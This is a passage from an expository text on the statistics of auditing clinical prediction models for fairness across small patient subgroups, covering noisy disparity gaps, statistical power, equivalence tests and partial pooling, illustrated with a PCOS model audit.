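If the PCOS model had a true accuracy of 88% in all three age groups, the measured gap between the best and worst groups would still average about 11 points. With 13, 66 and 29 women, the standard errors of the three accuracies would be 9.0, 4.0 and 6.0 points, and those of the three pairwise differences would be 9.9, 10.8 and 7.2 points. For a bell curve centred on zero, the average absolute value is 0.80 standard errors, so the average pairwise gaps would be 7.9, 8.7 and 5.8 points. The difference between the largest and smallest of three numbers is always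 half the sum of the pairwise gaps, which gives about 11 points here.

The observed gap was 21.7 points, roughly twice that. Randomly shuffling the 13 errors among the 108 women would give a gap at least as large about 6% of the time. This single test for age accounts for comparing the best group with the worst, which the p-value of 0.054 doesn't.

Splitting the same patients into more groups makes the problem worse, because each group is smaller and there are more groups that could have an extreme result. The approximate averages below assume 1,000 patients and a true accuracy of 88% in every group.

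| Equal groups | Patients in each | Average largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 2 points |
| 5 | 200 | 5 points |
| 10 | 100 | 10 points |
| 20 | 50 | 17 points |

An audit by 20 ethnic groups will tend to show a larger disparity than an audit by sex, even if the model is equally fair in both respects. A fixed limit on the disparity can't correct for this. With the age groups in the PCOS audit, a model that was equally accurate for every group would exceed a 10-point limit in roughly half of all samples. Ferrara and colleagues also object to fixed limits in general, because the same limit applies to a group of 10 and a group of 10,000.

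### Subtracting the noise

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six summaries of this kind, including the largest-minus-smallest gap, the corresponding ratio and the average distance from the mean. All six came out too high in simulations. For the variance of performance across groups, they also derived by how much:

expected observed variance = true variance + average of the groups' squared standard errors

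The second term is noise, which an auditor can estimate from the counts and subtract. In the PCOS audit, the accuracies of the three age groups have a variance of 0.0148, and their estimated squared standard errors average 0.0069. Subtracting leaves 0.0079, which lowers the estimated standard deviation between groups from 12 percentage points to 9. With only three groups, that estimate is very rough.

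The subtraction can give a negative number, which Lum and colleagues replace with zero. Cochran used the same idea in 1954, and researchers who combine clinical studies use it to estimate how much treatment effects vary from study to study.

Confidence intervals for the variance between groups are harder to get right. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people and set the true accuracy to 80% in every group, so the true variance was zero. They bootstrapped each simulated dataset in the ordinary way, by resampling people within groups, and repeated the process 1,000 times. None of the 95% intervals included zero, with or without the subtraction.

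This happens because bootstrapping adds a second round of noise. The observed accuracies already differ by chance, with a variance of 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032. Resampling adds about the same amount of variance again, so the variance in a resample is about 0.0063. Subtracting the noise once leaves about 0.0031, and with 100 groups the estimates from the resamples vary too little around that value to reach zero.

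Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both rounds. For a group of n people with accuracy p in the resample, the double correction is

2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n²

The next table shows how often the 95% intervals included the true variance. In the unequal scenarios, group sizes ran from 10 to 90 and true accuracies from 10% to 90%.

| Scenario | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
|---|---|---|---|
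| Equal sizes, equal accuracy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal accuracy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal accuracy | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal accuracy | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

They also tried the method on real data, the Adult dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. They trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year and compared its recall across five racial groups and eight age groups. White people made up 86% of the test set, while the oldest age group made up 0.1%. The ordinary intervals excluded zero for both race and age, which an auditor would read as firm evidence of a disparity. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so the data are compatible with equal recall but don't establish it.

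The method has limits that matter for clinical audits. The simulations behind the table used 100 groups, whereas a trait in the PCOS audit has two or three. The correction is also too small for tiny groups, because it estimates noise from p(1 − p), which is zero whenever the model gets everyone in a group right or everyone wrong. A group of one person always has an accuracy of 0 or 100%, so it adds nothing to the correction even though its accuracy is the noisiest. The method also estimates the variance across groups, which doesn't show which group is doing badly.

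### From measuring gaps to testing them

Later researchers have adopted the diagnosis more than the double-corrected estimator. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) compared the largest-minus-smallest gap with the distribution of gaps that would arise if all groups performed equally. They obtained this distribution by resampling patients together with all their images, and they corrected for the number of models tested.

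A large gap in a large test set can remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Of 117 chest X-ray models tested at two hospitals, with roughly 10,000 patients in each test set, none showed a significant racial difference in AUC within either hospital. But 107 showed a significant racial difference in false positive rate at the first hospital, with a median gap of 12 false alarms per 100 images without the finding, and 54 did at the second, with a median gap of 6 per 100.

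Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, go further and stop measuring gaps. They ask instead whether the model meets a minimum level of performance in every group, and someone has to choose that minimum. Their test has two versions, which differ in where they place the burden of proof. Until the data show otherwise, the optimist presumes that the model meets the minimum and the pessimist presumes that it doesn't.

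In the PCOS audit, the model was correct for nine of the 13 women under 25. With a one-sided 95% limit, the optimist would accept any minimum accuracy up to 90%, and the pessimist would accept none above 48%. If a clinic required 80%, the model would pass the optimist's test for this group and fail the pessimist's. The pessimist's version gives developers a reason to recruit more patients from small groups, because the model can't pass without enough evidence.

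Himmelreich and colleagues use the Wald standard error, which is zero when the model makes no errors. Three correct answers out of three would therefore satisfy even the pessimist at any minimum below 100%. Using a Wilson or Clopper–Pearson limit avoids this problem.

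## How many patients a group needs, and what to conclude with too few

Himmelreich and colleagues' pessimist fails a model until there is enough evidence about every group. The number of patients needed depends on how small a gap the auditor wants to detect.

### Power and the minimum detectable difference

Power is the probability that a significance test will detect a true difference of a given size. Researchers usually plan for 80%, which means the test will miss a difference of that size one time in five. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that the test would detect with that probability, given the number of patients available.

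A gap is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed gap varies around the true one, so a true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors would be significant only half the time. Raising that to 80% takes another 0.84 standard errors, which gives

minimum detectable difference = 2.80 × standard error of the difference

If each group has d patients in its denominator and the true values are p₁ and p₂, solving for d gives the number each group needs:

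d = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/(p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding.

Suppose a model's recall is 80% in one group and 70% in another. The formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21)/0.01, or about 290 patients with the disease in each group. If 26% of a group has the disease, as in the PCOS test set, the group needs about 1,100 patients in total. If that group makes up 12% of all patients, as women under 25 did, the whole test set needs about 9,300.

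| Recall in the two groups | Diseased patients per group | Patients in the small group | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 50% | 36 | 140 | 1,150 |
| 80% and 60% | 79 | 300 | 2,500 |
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 1,100 | 9,300 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 | 4,200 | 35,000 |

These totals are somewhat too high because the formula assumes groups of equal size. In a test set of 9,300, the other 88% of patients would include about 2,100 with the disease, so nearly all the uncertainty would come from the small group. After accounting for the unequal sizes, the small group would need about 180 diseased patients if it had the lower recall, and the test set could shrink to about 5,800. The small group would still need at least 165, however large the comparison group was. But a Bonferroni correction for 30 comparisons would roughly double the 290.

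The table uses the same formula to estimate what the PCOS audit could have found. It assumes a true recall of about 75%, the recall measured on the whole test set. The estimates are rough because the counts are so small.

| Comparison | Women with PCOS | Observed recall gap | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25, 25–35 | 5, 17 | 4 points | 62 points |
| Normal weight, overweight | 13, 11 | 21 points | 50 points |
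| Pregnant, not pregnant | 11, 17 | 4 points | 47 points |
| Married 5 years or less, over 5 years | 9, 19 | 12 points | 49 points |
| Regular exercise, none | 8, 20 | 18 points | 51 points |

If recall was 75% in one group, it would have to be below 30% in the other for the audit to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Planning for a target interval width

An auditor may simply want to measure a group's performance, without comparing it with another group's. The usual approach is to choose the width of the confidence interval in advance. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, suggest a 95% interval no wider than 10 percentage points. An interval is 2 × 1.96 standard errors wide, so the denominator has to be

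d = 15.4 × p(1 − p)/width²

With the PCOS model's overall results, a group would need the following numbers.

| Metric | Denominator needed | Patients in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 88% | 162 patients | 162 |
| Recall, 75% | 288 patients with PCOS | 1,110 |
| Precision, 78% | 266 flagged patients | 1,060 |

A group large enough to measure accuracy well is therefore far too small to measure recall or precision well. If two groups have intervals of the same width, the minimum detectable difference between them is nearly equal to that width. The interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, and the detectable difference is 2.80 × √2, or 3.96, standard errors. Readers can use this as a quick check on any audit that reports intervals.

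The formula becomes unreliable when the expected recall is near 100%. Whittle and colleagues apply it to a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate. At a risk threshold of 30%, they expect a recall of 87%, and the formula gives a sample size of 413 patients, 178 of whom deteriorate. At a threshold of 10%, they expect a recall of 99%, and the formula gives only 42 patients, 19 of whom deteriorate. That sample is too small, because the model would probably flag all 19, and the Wilson interval would then run from 83% to 100%, which is wider than the target. The small sample size would not matter in their example, because they need 949 patients anyway to measure the calibration slope.

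A study can also miss its target interval width by chance. In *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) propose choosing a sample size that gives a high probability, such as 90%, of an interval at least as narrow as the target. They note that the calculation also works within subgroups. The interval may be too wide because the group happens to include too few patients with the disease. A group of 1,115 patients with a prevalence of 26% has only about an even chance of including at least 290 with the disease. It would need about 1,190 patients for a 90% chance.

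Some researchers use rules of thumb instead. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites advice from the biostatistician Ewout Steyerberg to have at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, and preferably more than 250 of each. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, accept such rules as a starting point but object that they ignore the particular model and setting. The rules are also meant for a whole test set, not for each group within it. Even if each of two groups had 100 patients with the disease and recall was 80% in one of them, a comparison could reliably detect only a drop of about 18 percentage points in the other. With 250 in each, it could detect a drop of about 11 points.

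### What larger datasets can detect

The PCOS test set is unusually small, but much larger datasets run into the same problem. *KAISEN* demonstrates this with simulated patients, 12,000 for each of 16 diseases, whom it groups by 15 traits. For each trait, it reports the largest equalized-odds difference between any two groups, which is the gap in recall or in false positive rate, whichever is larger. Next to it, it gives a minimum detectable difference:

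2.80 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7/n)

Here n is the number of diseased patients in the trait's smallest group, because recall depends only on them. The rate of 0.3 is an assumption. The table shows averages across the 16 diseases for five of the traits.

| Trait | Diseased patients in smallest group | Observed gap | Minimum detectable difference | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 39 | 0.509 | 0.29 | 16 of 16 |
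| Race | 9 | 0.274 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Age | 30 | 0.113 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 112 | 0.095 | 0.17 | 16 of 16 |
| Sex | 149 | 0.034 | 0.15 | 0 of 16 |

The age gap was never statistically significant, although it was larger than the disability gap, which always was. The smallest age group had only 30 diseased patients, so the audit could reliably detect only gaps about three times as large as the observed age gap. A reader who saw only the significance tests would miss this and conclude that the models treated age groups more equally than disabled and non-disabled patients.

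By this standard, 12 of the 15 traits were underpowered, meaning that the observed gap was smaller than the minimum detectable difference. Ten of those 12 nevertheless had significant gaps in at least 11 diseases. A gap can be significant at only 70% of the minimum detectable difference, because 1.96 is 70% of 2.80. The formula also overstates the minimum detectable difference, because it treats both groups as being as small as the smaller one and ignores that a gap in false positive rates is based on healthy patients, who are more numerous. *KAISEN*'s figure is therefore better used as a warning about weak evidence than as a strict limit on what a test can detect.

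When patients are grouped by more than one trait, the calculated minimum detectable difference can be impossibly large. When *KAISEN* splits patients by race and insurance, the smallest group has an average of three diseased patients and the minimum detectable difference is 1.02, but no gap can exceed 1. The same split has the largest observed gap in the study, 0.703, which *KAISEN* reports without a significance test.

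*Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) found similarly small numbers in real patients. It tested a model that predicts death in intensive care on 4,400 stays from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, and divided the stays by ethnicity, gender and insurance into 30 groups of 9 to 817 patients. The groups had between 1 and 101 deaths each, with a median of 5. Only one group, white men with Medicare, had at least 100 deaths, and 13 groups had fewer than five. Even between the two groups with the most deaths, white men and white women with Medicare, the minimum detectable difference in recall is about 18 points.

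Al Noman and colleagues focus on groups with at least 100 patients and at least five deaths. One such group is 106 Black women whose insurance is classed as "Other". The model's recall was 40% for them, against 94% for Black women with Medicare. But only five of the 106 women died, and the model flagged two of those five, so the Wilson interval runs from 12% to 77%. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.021 for the difference. That would be notable for a single planned comparison, but 30 groups allow 435 pairwise comparisons. Al Noman and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is imprecise.

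Statistical power also falls quickly in other studies as groups are defined by more traits. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) examines how often equally good clinical models disagree about the same patients. Its analysis had adequate power for 75% of groups defined by one trait, 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three.

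### Sample size for developing a model

Small groups also cause problems when researchers build a model, but the required sample size is calculated differently. In *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) ask how many patients developers need before a model's risk estimates for individuals become reasonably certain. Their example model predicts acute kidney injury in intensive care, using a database of 20,413 patients. Standard criteria for the population as a whole require at least 511 patients. A random sample of that size would include about 370 white patients, 40 Black patients and 13 Asian patients.

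The minimum number of patients and the precision of predictions for each group depend on whether ethnicity is one of the model's inputs. If it isn't, all patients contribute to the same estimates, and the 95% uncertainty interval around a patient's predicted risk is 17 percentage points wide on average for both white and Asian patients. If ethnicity is an input, the model has to estimate a separate effect for each group. The minimum rises to 795 patients, and the average interval is 13 points wide for white patients but 35 for Asian patients.

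These numbers describe uncertainty in the predictions, while an audit measures how often the predictions are right, which takes far more patients from each group. About 17% of patients in the database developed a kidney injury, so 13 Asian patients would include about two cases. With two cases, recall could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Even a test set of all 20,413 patients would include only about 88 cases among the 508 Asian patients, assuming the same risk. If recall was 80% for white patients, the audit would reliably detect a difference only if recall for Asian patients was about 66% or lower.

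### Why a non-significant gap doesn't show fairness

Suppose the PCOS model's true recall was 77% in women who weren't pregnant and 57% in pregnant women. With 17 and 11 cases, a test would detect this 20-point gap only about one time in five, and Fisher's exact test would detect it less often. An audit would therefore usually find "no significant difference" because it had too few cases, even though the gap was real.

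Low power also exaggerates the gaps that do reach significance. With 17 and 11 cases, the observed gap must be at least about 33 points to be significant. Any audit that detected the true 20-point gap would therefore overstate it by more than half.

To show that two groups are treated alike, an auditor can use an equivalence test, which reverses the usual null hypothesis. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest tolerable gap, and the null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least that large. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) explains that the standard procedure is two one-sided tests, one for each direction. Both reject at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error.

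With a margin of 10 points, an interval from −4 to 6 shows equivalence, and an interval from 12 to 30 shows a gap that is too large. An interval from −5 to 25 is inconclusive. An interval from 1 to 5 shows a real difference that is small enough to tolerate, but an ordinary significance test would show only that there is a disparity.

In the PCOS audit, recall differed by 4 points between pregnant women and the others, but the 90% interval runs from 22 points in favour of pregnant women to 31 points against them. The model would pass an equivalence test only if the margin were above 31 points, so the audit provides almost no evidence of equal recall.

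*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends equivalence tests for regulatory audits because, like the pessimist's test, they put the burden of proof on the company. The paper is about prices, but the same burden would give a company selling a clinical model a reason to supply enough data.

Showing that a model's recall is equivalent in two groups takes many patients. If recall is truly 80% in both groups and the margin is 10 points, an audit needs about 270 diseased patients per group for 80% power. If recall is truly 80% in one group and 75% in the other, the difference is still within the margin, but showing this with the same power takes about 860 per group. The auditor should justify the margin on clinical grounds and fix it before seeing the results. A 10-point margin allows up to ten more missed cases per 100 sick patients in the group with lower recall. That may be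 acceptable for a disorder that doctors will probably catch at the next visit, but hardly for sepsis.

### The dispute over inconclusive groups

Most small groups will neither show a significant gap nor pass an equivalence test. Researchers disagree about what should happen then.

Requiring statistical significance before acting could leave the patients with the least data unprotected. Ferrara and colleagues calculate how extreme a group's results would have to be for a test to detect unequal treatment, and warn that a group of only a few people may never provide conclusive evidence, however large the disparity. The PCOS model, for example, missed 7 of 28 cases. If a group included only two of the 28 and the model had missed both, the p-value would be 0.056. A clinic that waited for significance would do nothing for this group, even though the model had missed every case in it.

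The opposite worry is that people will act on noise. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) argues that training methods that penalise every observed gap make models less accurate to remove gaps that don't exist. A clinic could make a similar mistake by lowering the risk threshold for a group whose recall was low by chance. A lower threshold raises recall but reduces precision, as it did in the diabetic retinopathy model. Patients in that group would then get many more false alarms than others, even though the model's true recall for them was never unusually low.

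*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes counting only the part of a gap that chance can't explain, measured as the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. The fast-food gap in precision, with an interval of 6 to 66 points, would count as 6 points instead of 39. This prevents overreaction, but every gap whose interval includes zero counts as zero, whether the model performs equally well for the group or the group is very small.

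When the evidence about a group is inconclusive, the clinic still has to decide whether to use the model or do something else for the next patient from that group. It faces the same decision for each patient while it waits for more data.

### Weighing the costs of each error

Net benefit is designed for such choices. It counts the true positives, subtracts the false positives, which get a smaller weight according to how much less harm they do than a missed case, and divides the result by the number of patients. Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that the option with the highest expected net benefit is the best choice however uncertain the estimates are, so the choice doesn't depend on a significance test.

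The model flagged 8 of the 11 pregnant women with PCOS and 2 of the 23 without it. Giving every pregnant woman a full diagnostic work-up instead would find the three missed cases but add 21 unnecessary work-ups, or seven per extra case found. A clinic should test everyone if it considers a missed case worse than seven unnecessary work-ups, and otherwise use the model. The choice also depends on prevalence. If 10% of the women had PCOS rather than 32%, and the model's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, testing everyone would add about 30 unnecessary work-ups per extra case found.

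Uncertainty also matters when deciding whether to collect more data. Sadatsafavi and colleagues calculate the expected gain in net benefit from a study of a given size. More data are valuable if they could change the clinic's choice. Data from another hundred pregnant women would be useful to a clinic that equates a missed case with about seven work-ups, because a few more errors either way could change which option is better, but probably not to a clinic that equates it with one. For the COVID-19 model in their example, the required sample was considerably smaller when based on net benefit than when based on precise calibration.

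The consequences of errors vary between clinical tasks, and *KAISEN* gives three examples. When a model predicts readmission to hospital, a false alarm wastes a nurse's visit, while a missed patient goes home without support. A missed case of sepsis can be fatal within hours, but too many false alarms lead staff to ignore the real ones, so *KAISEN* recommends comparing missed cases at a fixed alarm rate. Calibration matters most when doctors use a predicted risk of death in conversations about whether to continue treatment, because an overestimate for one group could lead them to limit that group's care too early.

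### Restricting use and gathering more data

A hospital can decide not to use the model for a group until there is better evidence. Patients lose little if they get a careful examination by a specialist instead, but if the alternative is a long wait or no screening, withholding a model that works moderately well could do more harm than using it. The hospital also loses a source of evidence about the model's performance in that group, unless it keeps running the model in the background and compares its predictions with later diagnoses.

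Recruiting directly from the group takes far fewer participants than enlarging the whole test set. A study that needs 290 women under 25 with PCOS would have to enrol about 9,300 women of all ages, but only about 1,100 if it enrolled only women under 25. To measure only recall, it could enrol 290 women under 25 already known to have PCOS. However, precision can't be calculated from that sample alone, and women with a known diagnosis may have more obvious symptoms than those the model would be used on in practice.

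Hospitals can also combine their test sets. The PCOS test set had five women under 25 with the disorder, so reaching 290 would take 58 test sets like it. Combining data works best if the model performs similarly at every hospital, which isn't guaranteed. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* examined whether training data from other hospitals improve a model for each ethnic group. At one hospital, adding patients from any of the others raised accuracy for white and Black patients but lowered it for patients in the "Other" category. Each test set had only 400 patients, so some of the changes in small groups may be chance. Although the experiment concerned training rather than testing, it is a reason to report each hospital's results next to the combined figure. Statistical methods can also use information from other groups without treating all patients as interchangeable.

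Monitoring a model after deployment adds evidence over time. *KAISEN* simulated a monitor that tracked the gap between patients with commercial insurance and those with Medicaid or no insurance, in successive batches of 1,200. Partway through, the simulation made the model miss more cases in the second group. At the middle of three alarm settings, the monitor detected the change in 40 of 48 runs, after about 3,000 patients on average, and raised 27 false alarms. A stricter setting reduced false alarms to 11, but the monitor detected only 38 changes and took longer.

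The disadvantaged group in that simulation made up about 30% of patients, and a smaller group would take much longer to assess. If a clinic sees 1,000 patients a year, 12% of them belong to the group, and 26% of the group have the disease, it will see about 31 cases a year from that group. Reaching 290 cases would take more than nine years. To count the cases the model missed, the clinic would also have to find out which unflagged patients had the disease.

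## Estimating a small group's performance with data from other groups

Few auditors can wait nine years for enough cases from a small group. They usually drop the group from the analysis or, as Herlihy and colleagues describe, merge it with other small groups into a category such as "other", and either choice can hide harm.

A minimum group size of 20 would have removed women under 25, the group with the lowest accuracy, from the PCOS audit. The two remaining age groups had an accuracy of about 90%. Merging women under 25 with those aged 25 to 35 would also have hidden the low accuracy, because the combined group has 69 correct predictions out of 79 (87%), almost the same as the 88% for the whole test set.

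Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson audited a model that a health system in the American Midwest used to help decide which COVID-19 patients to transfer to a dedicated hospital. For lack of data, they put everyone who was neither white nor Black into one group, which included both Asian and American Indian patients. In *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023), they consider the figure for that group of little use, because the model probably performs differently for different patients in it. Their new analysis has five groups, but they still had to count 14 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients as Asian, and they left out patients who had marked "other" or more than one race.

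### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between merging the groups' data, which assumes that patients from different groups are interchangeable, and estimating each group's performance separately, which assumes that the groups are unrelated.

Suppose an auditor expects the PCOS model's accuracy in any age group to be near 88%, and trusts this expectation as much as a result from 20 patients. This is the auditor's prior. The 20 imaginary patients contribute 17.6 correct predictions, which the auditor adds to the 9 correct predictions among the 13 women under 25:

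(9 + 17.6)/(13 + 20) = 26.6/33 = 81%

The result is a weighted average of the group's own 69%, which has a weight of 13/33 (39%), and the prior's 88%, which has the remaining 61%. Statisticians call this pull towards the centre shrinkage, and it is weaker in larger groups. The data from the 66 women aged 25 to 35 have a weight of 77%, and their estimate only moves from 90.9% to 90.2%.

The answer depends heavily on how many patients the prior is worth.

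| Prior worth | Under 25 | 25–35 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 patients | 69.2% | 90.9% | 21.7 points |
| 5 patients | 74.4% | 90.7% | 16.3 points |
| 20 patients | 80.6% | 90.2% | 9.6 points |
| 50 patients | 84.1% | 89.7% | 5.5 points |
| 100 patients | 85.8% | 89.2% | 3.3 points |

An auditor who could choose the weight freely could report almost any gap between 3 and 22 points from the same data.

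### Estimating the weight from the data

The right weight for the prior depends on how much the model's true accuracy varies between groups. If it hardly varies, the other groups are a good guide and the prior should get a lot of weight. The prior is worth σ²/τ² patients, where σ² is the variance of a single patient's result and τ² is the variance of true accuracy between groups. At an accuracy of 88%, a prior worth 20 patients assumes that a group's true accuracy typically differs from the average by about 7 percentage points.

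Empirical Bayes methods estimate τ² from the data by subtracting the noise from the observed spread, much as Lum and colleagues do. Herlihy and colleagues use this formula for G groups, where n_a is the size of group a, Z_a its observed accuracy, Z̄ the overall accuracy and n the total number of patients:

τ² = (Σ n_a(Z_a − Z̄)² − (G − 1)σ²)/(n − Σ n_a²/n)

For the three age groups in the PCOS audit, σ² is about 0.101 and the formula gives (0.522 − 0.202)/58.3 = 0.0055. The prior therefore carries as much weight as about 18 patients. The method also re-estimates the centre at 86%, and the pooled accuracy for women under 25 is 79%.

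With only three groups, this estimate is no more stable than the raw percentage. If the model had been right about one more woman under 25, the prior would have had the weight of more than 250 patients, and the pooled accuracy would have been 88%. If it had been wrong about one more, the prior would have had the weight of 8 patients, and the pooled accuracy would have been 70%. The raw accuracy would have been 77% and 62% in these two cases. If the auditor had fixed the prior's weight at 20 patients in advance, each change would have moved the pooled accuracy by only three points.

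Fully Bayesian methods average over many plausible values of τ instead of choosing one, but they need a prior for τ, and the choice of prior also matters when there are few groups. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a trial of two lymphoma treatments in 1,202 patients. The hazard ratio, which is below 1 if the new treatment delays relapse or death, was 0.66 overall but 1.17 in low-risk patients, who had only 40 relapses or deaths. Six versions of partial pooling gave hazard ratios from 0.68 to 0.89 for these patients. All six changed an apparent harm into a benefit, but the size of the benefit varied with the model and prior. Wolbers and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with several priors.

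### Borrowing from similar groups

Simple partial pooling pulls every group's estimate towards the same average. When groups are defined by several traits, an auditor can instead give more weight to data from groups that share more of those traits. For example, data from other women over 80 and from younger Hispanic women are probably more informative about Hispanic women over 80 than data from young white men.

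Herlihy and colleagues propose structured regression, which predicts each group's raw metric from the group's age band, sex and race, and from clinical averages such as the number of earlier hospital stays. The regression also includes a separate term for each combined group, so without a penalty on the size of its coefficients it would reproduce the raw figures exactly. The penalty prevents this unless the data support it, and a very large penalty gives every group the same value. The auditor chooses the penalty by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the regression to part of the data and checking it on the rest. Larger groups get more weight because the method assumes that the variance of a group's metric is inversely proportional to the group's size.

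Structured regression was tested on a model that predicts readmission to hospital within 30 days. The model's performance on 73,988 admissions of people with diabetes was taken as the truth, and 20 test sets of 5,000 admissions were drawn from them. Structured regression, empirical Bayes and the James–Stein estimator, a shrinkage method from 1961, were all much more accurate than the raw figures, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. The three performed similarly, though structured regression tended to do best in the small groups. Its confidence intervals had close to the stated coverage and were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones. A 20% reduction is equivalent to having about 56% more patients.

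These results may overstate how well shrinkage works. In a separate analysis, Herlihy and colleagues detected no variation between groups in AUC, precision or the share of missed cases. They rightly attribute this to small samples rather than equal performance. But if the groups really do differ little on those metrics, any method that pulls their estimates together will do well.

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) requires only each group's metric and size, plus an estimate of the noise. The method assumes that the raw metrics follow bell curves around the true values, and that each true value is the sum of an overall effect, an effect for each trait and effects for combinations of traits. It sets the likely size of each kind of effect using Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates the average squared error of the pooled figures without knowing the true values,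 so no patients have to be set aside.

SureMap was more accurate than structured regression on diabetes records and census data, particularly for small groups. On voice recordings, it was about as accurate as a version of James–Stein. Khodak and colleagues excluded the rarest groups, those with fewer than 40 records in the full dataset, because even the full dataset had too few records to establish the model's true performance on them.

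Several hospitals using the same model could also use SureMap to pool their results by sharing figures for each group instead of patient records. In a test with census data from 50 US states and territories, this typically halved the error of the raw figures and increased it in only two places. Data from even one other site helped. The multi-site tests used census and speech data, so they don't show how well pooling would work between hospitals, where patients and diagnostic practices may differ more.

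### Modelling the scores

Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, model the risk scores rather than the metrics. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a second model, the evaluation model, that describes how the scores are distributed among sick and healthy patients, given their age, sex, race and other traits.
2. Check that it predicts the scores of left-out patients at least as well as a smoothed histogram of the group's own scores. If it doesn't, revise it or return to the raw figures.
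3. Simulate a large number of scores for each group and compute the metrics from them.
4. Repeat the process on bootstrap samples to get confidence intervals.

A single evaluation model can provide AUC, as well as precision and the false positive rate at any threshold. Structured regression needs a separate fit for each metric, but it also works for models that don't produce scores.

Miller and colleagues simulated heart-risk scores for five million people in six settings and drew smaller samples from them. In every setting, at least one evaluation model gave more accurate metrics than the raw figures, but an auditor has to pick the right one. In the two settings where traits interacted, for instance where the effect of age depended on race, an evaluation model without interactions estimated AUC much less accurately than the raw figures did. The check in the second step detected this problem,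 but it would be less reliable in a group of 13, where there are few scores to check against.

Herlihy and colleagues compared this method with the three shrinkage methods and found it clearly less accurate. Its intervals were the narrowest but missed the true value too often. Miller and colleagues also report slight overconfidence. Herlihy and colleagues developed a competing method, and their comparison covers one clinical dataset. Even so, there seems little reason to prefer the more complicated approach for a simple metric such as accuracy.

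### Splitting up the overall error rate

Wastvedt and colleagues start from the share of cases that the model misses overall and adjust it for each group:

group's miss rate = overall miss rate × (group's share of missed cases/group's share of all cases)

The PCOS model missed 7 of 28 cases, or 25%. Pregnant women made up 3 of the 7 missed cases (43%) and 11 of all 28 (39%), so their miss rate is 25% × 43/39, or 27%. Dividing 3 by 11 gives the same result. The estimate becomes more precise only when the auditor replaces these raw shares with shares estimated by regression models fitted to all patients.

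This requires the extra assumption that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, risk does not differ between groups. That is a strong assumption for an audit of race, since illness can also depend on housing, work or earlier care that is missing from the records. Wastvedt and colleagues report that their estimates still performed well in simulations that violated it. They also estimate what would have happened to patients without a transfer, because a transfer may prevent the outcome that the model predicted.

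When applied to data from 3,649 COVID-19 patients, the method gave a much narrower interval for Black patients, although the data included only 11 missed cases in this group. American Indian and Alaska Native patients made up 1.5% of the total, or about 55 people. The older method estimated that the model missed every case in this group and gave no interval. The new estimate was less extreme, but its interval ran from 0 to 100%.

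The method can also use patients without a risk score or known outcome to learn which characteristics are common in each group. Wastvedt and colleagues had 8,449 such patients from the same health system, but the procedure that decides how much to borrow gave them a weight of only 0.4%, so they contributed almost nothing.

### Patients without a confirmed diagnosis

A hospital may have risk scores for thousands of patients but confirmed diagnoses for only a few hundred, because confirming them takes time. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) cites estimates of 2 to 15 minutes per medical image and up to 10 minutes per discharge summary.

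The Infairness method uses the patients in each group whose disease status has been confirmed to fit a regression that predicts the diagnosis from the model's score and other variables. It then assigns each remaining patient a probability of disease. If those probabilities add up to 100 in a group, and to 80 among the patients the model flagged, the estimated recall is 80%.

The patients with confirmed diagnoses have to be a random sample of all patients. With enough of them, the estimates approach the true values even if the regression is wrong, but a gain in precision is guaranteed only if the regression is right. In an audit of a model that identifies depression from health records, Infairness reduced the variance of the estimates by up to 64%, equivalent to having 2.8 times as many confirmed diagnoses.

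Infairness fits a separate regression for each group, so it also uses data from patients in that group whose diagnoses are unconfirmed, but no data from other groups. This avoids pulling an unusual group's estimate towards the average. However, each group needs enough confirmed diagnoses to support its own regression, and five cases are too few.

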